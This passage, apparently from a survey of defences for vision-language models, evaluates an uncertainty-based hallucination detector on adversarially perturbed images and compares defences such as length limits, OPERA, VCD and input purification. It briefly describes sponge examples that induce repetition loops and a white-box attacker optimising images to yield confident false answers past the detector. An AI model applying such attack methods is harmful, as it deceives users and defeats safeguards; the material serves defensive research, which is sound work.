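Here ηⱼ⁺ and ηⱼ⁻ measure the support for token j and the opposition to it, and eⱼ⁻ is the total evidence against it. Conflict is high when strong evidence points both ways. Ignorance is high when the model has little evidence to rule tokens out. A token adds 1 to the ignorance score if there is no evidence against it, but only 0.05 if that evidence totals 3. The detector averages each score over the tokens in the answer.

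The test on adversarial images used 400 yes/no questions and images perturbed by two gradient-based attacks. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The baseline is the entropy of the model's token probabilities.

| Model | Entropy | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
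| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MoF-7B | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Conflict averaged 0.84 and ignorance 0.86, but the results varied widely between models. Ignorance separated right and wrong answers almost perfectly on two of the models, while on InternVL2.5 neither score did noticeably better than entropy. On ordinary hallucinations, conflict averaged 0.76, only slightly above the 0.74 for entropy.

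The detector adds little to the time a model takes to answer. On InternVL2.5, computing conflict added about 1% to the time of an ordinary answer, and computing ignorance added about 5%. Methods that ask the model the same question ten times and compare the answers took about nine times as long as an ordinary answer.

False alarms are a bigger drawback. Suppose the operator sets a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 25% of right ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.86. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector catches 40 of them and raises about 240 false alarms. Someone has to check all 280 flagged answers, or users lose many correct ones.

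Huang and colleagues measured how well the detector separates wrong answers from right ones, not altered images from unaltered ones, so their results also don't show whether it can recognise an attack. A sponge example can go undetected if the model is confident in its long answer. The model may be very confident in a loop of repeated words, since each repetition makes the next one more likely. The main tests don't include an attacker who knows about the detector. With white-box access, such an attacker could add the uncertainty scores to the loss and look for a false answer that the model gives with little conflict or ignorance.

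### Comparing the defences

In the table, "in principle" means that the mechanism should help, but the evidence above doesn't include a direct test on a vision-language model.

| Defence | Hallucination | Cost | Steering | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Only by removing later text | Yes | No | Cuts off long honest answers |
| Quotas and scheduling | No | Yes | Only slows attacks that need many queries | Attackers can use several accounts |
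| Repetition detection | No | Loops only | No | Misses varied text |
| Boosted end-of-sequence token | No | In principle | No | May end honest answers early |
| OPERA | Yes on LLaVA-1.5, little on MiniGPT-4 | No | Not tested | Requires beam search |
| VCD | Weak under attack | No | Not tested | Processes a second copy of the image |
| "Less is more" | Unclear | In principle | Not tested | Requires retraining |
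| LURE | Weak under attack | No | Not tested | Requires a second model |
| Stopping before a sink | Yes on InstructBLIP, not on MiniGPT-4 | In principle | No | Answers 35–55% shorter |
| Local Perception Search | Small gains | No, adds to it | Not tested | Writes each sentence several times |
| Robust encoder | In principle | In principle | In principle | Lower accuracy on unaltered images |
| Purification | In principle | Partly, with simple processing | In principle | Can remove or invent details |
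| Uncertainty detection | Flags some wrong answers | Not tested | Not tested | Many false alarms |
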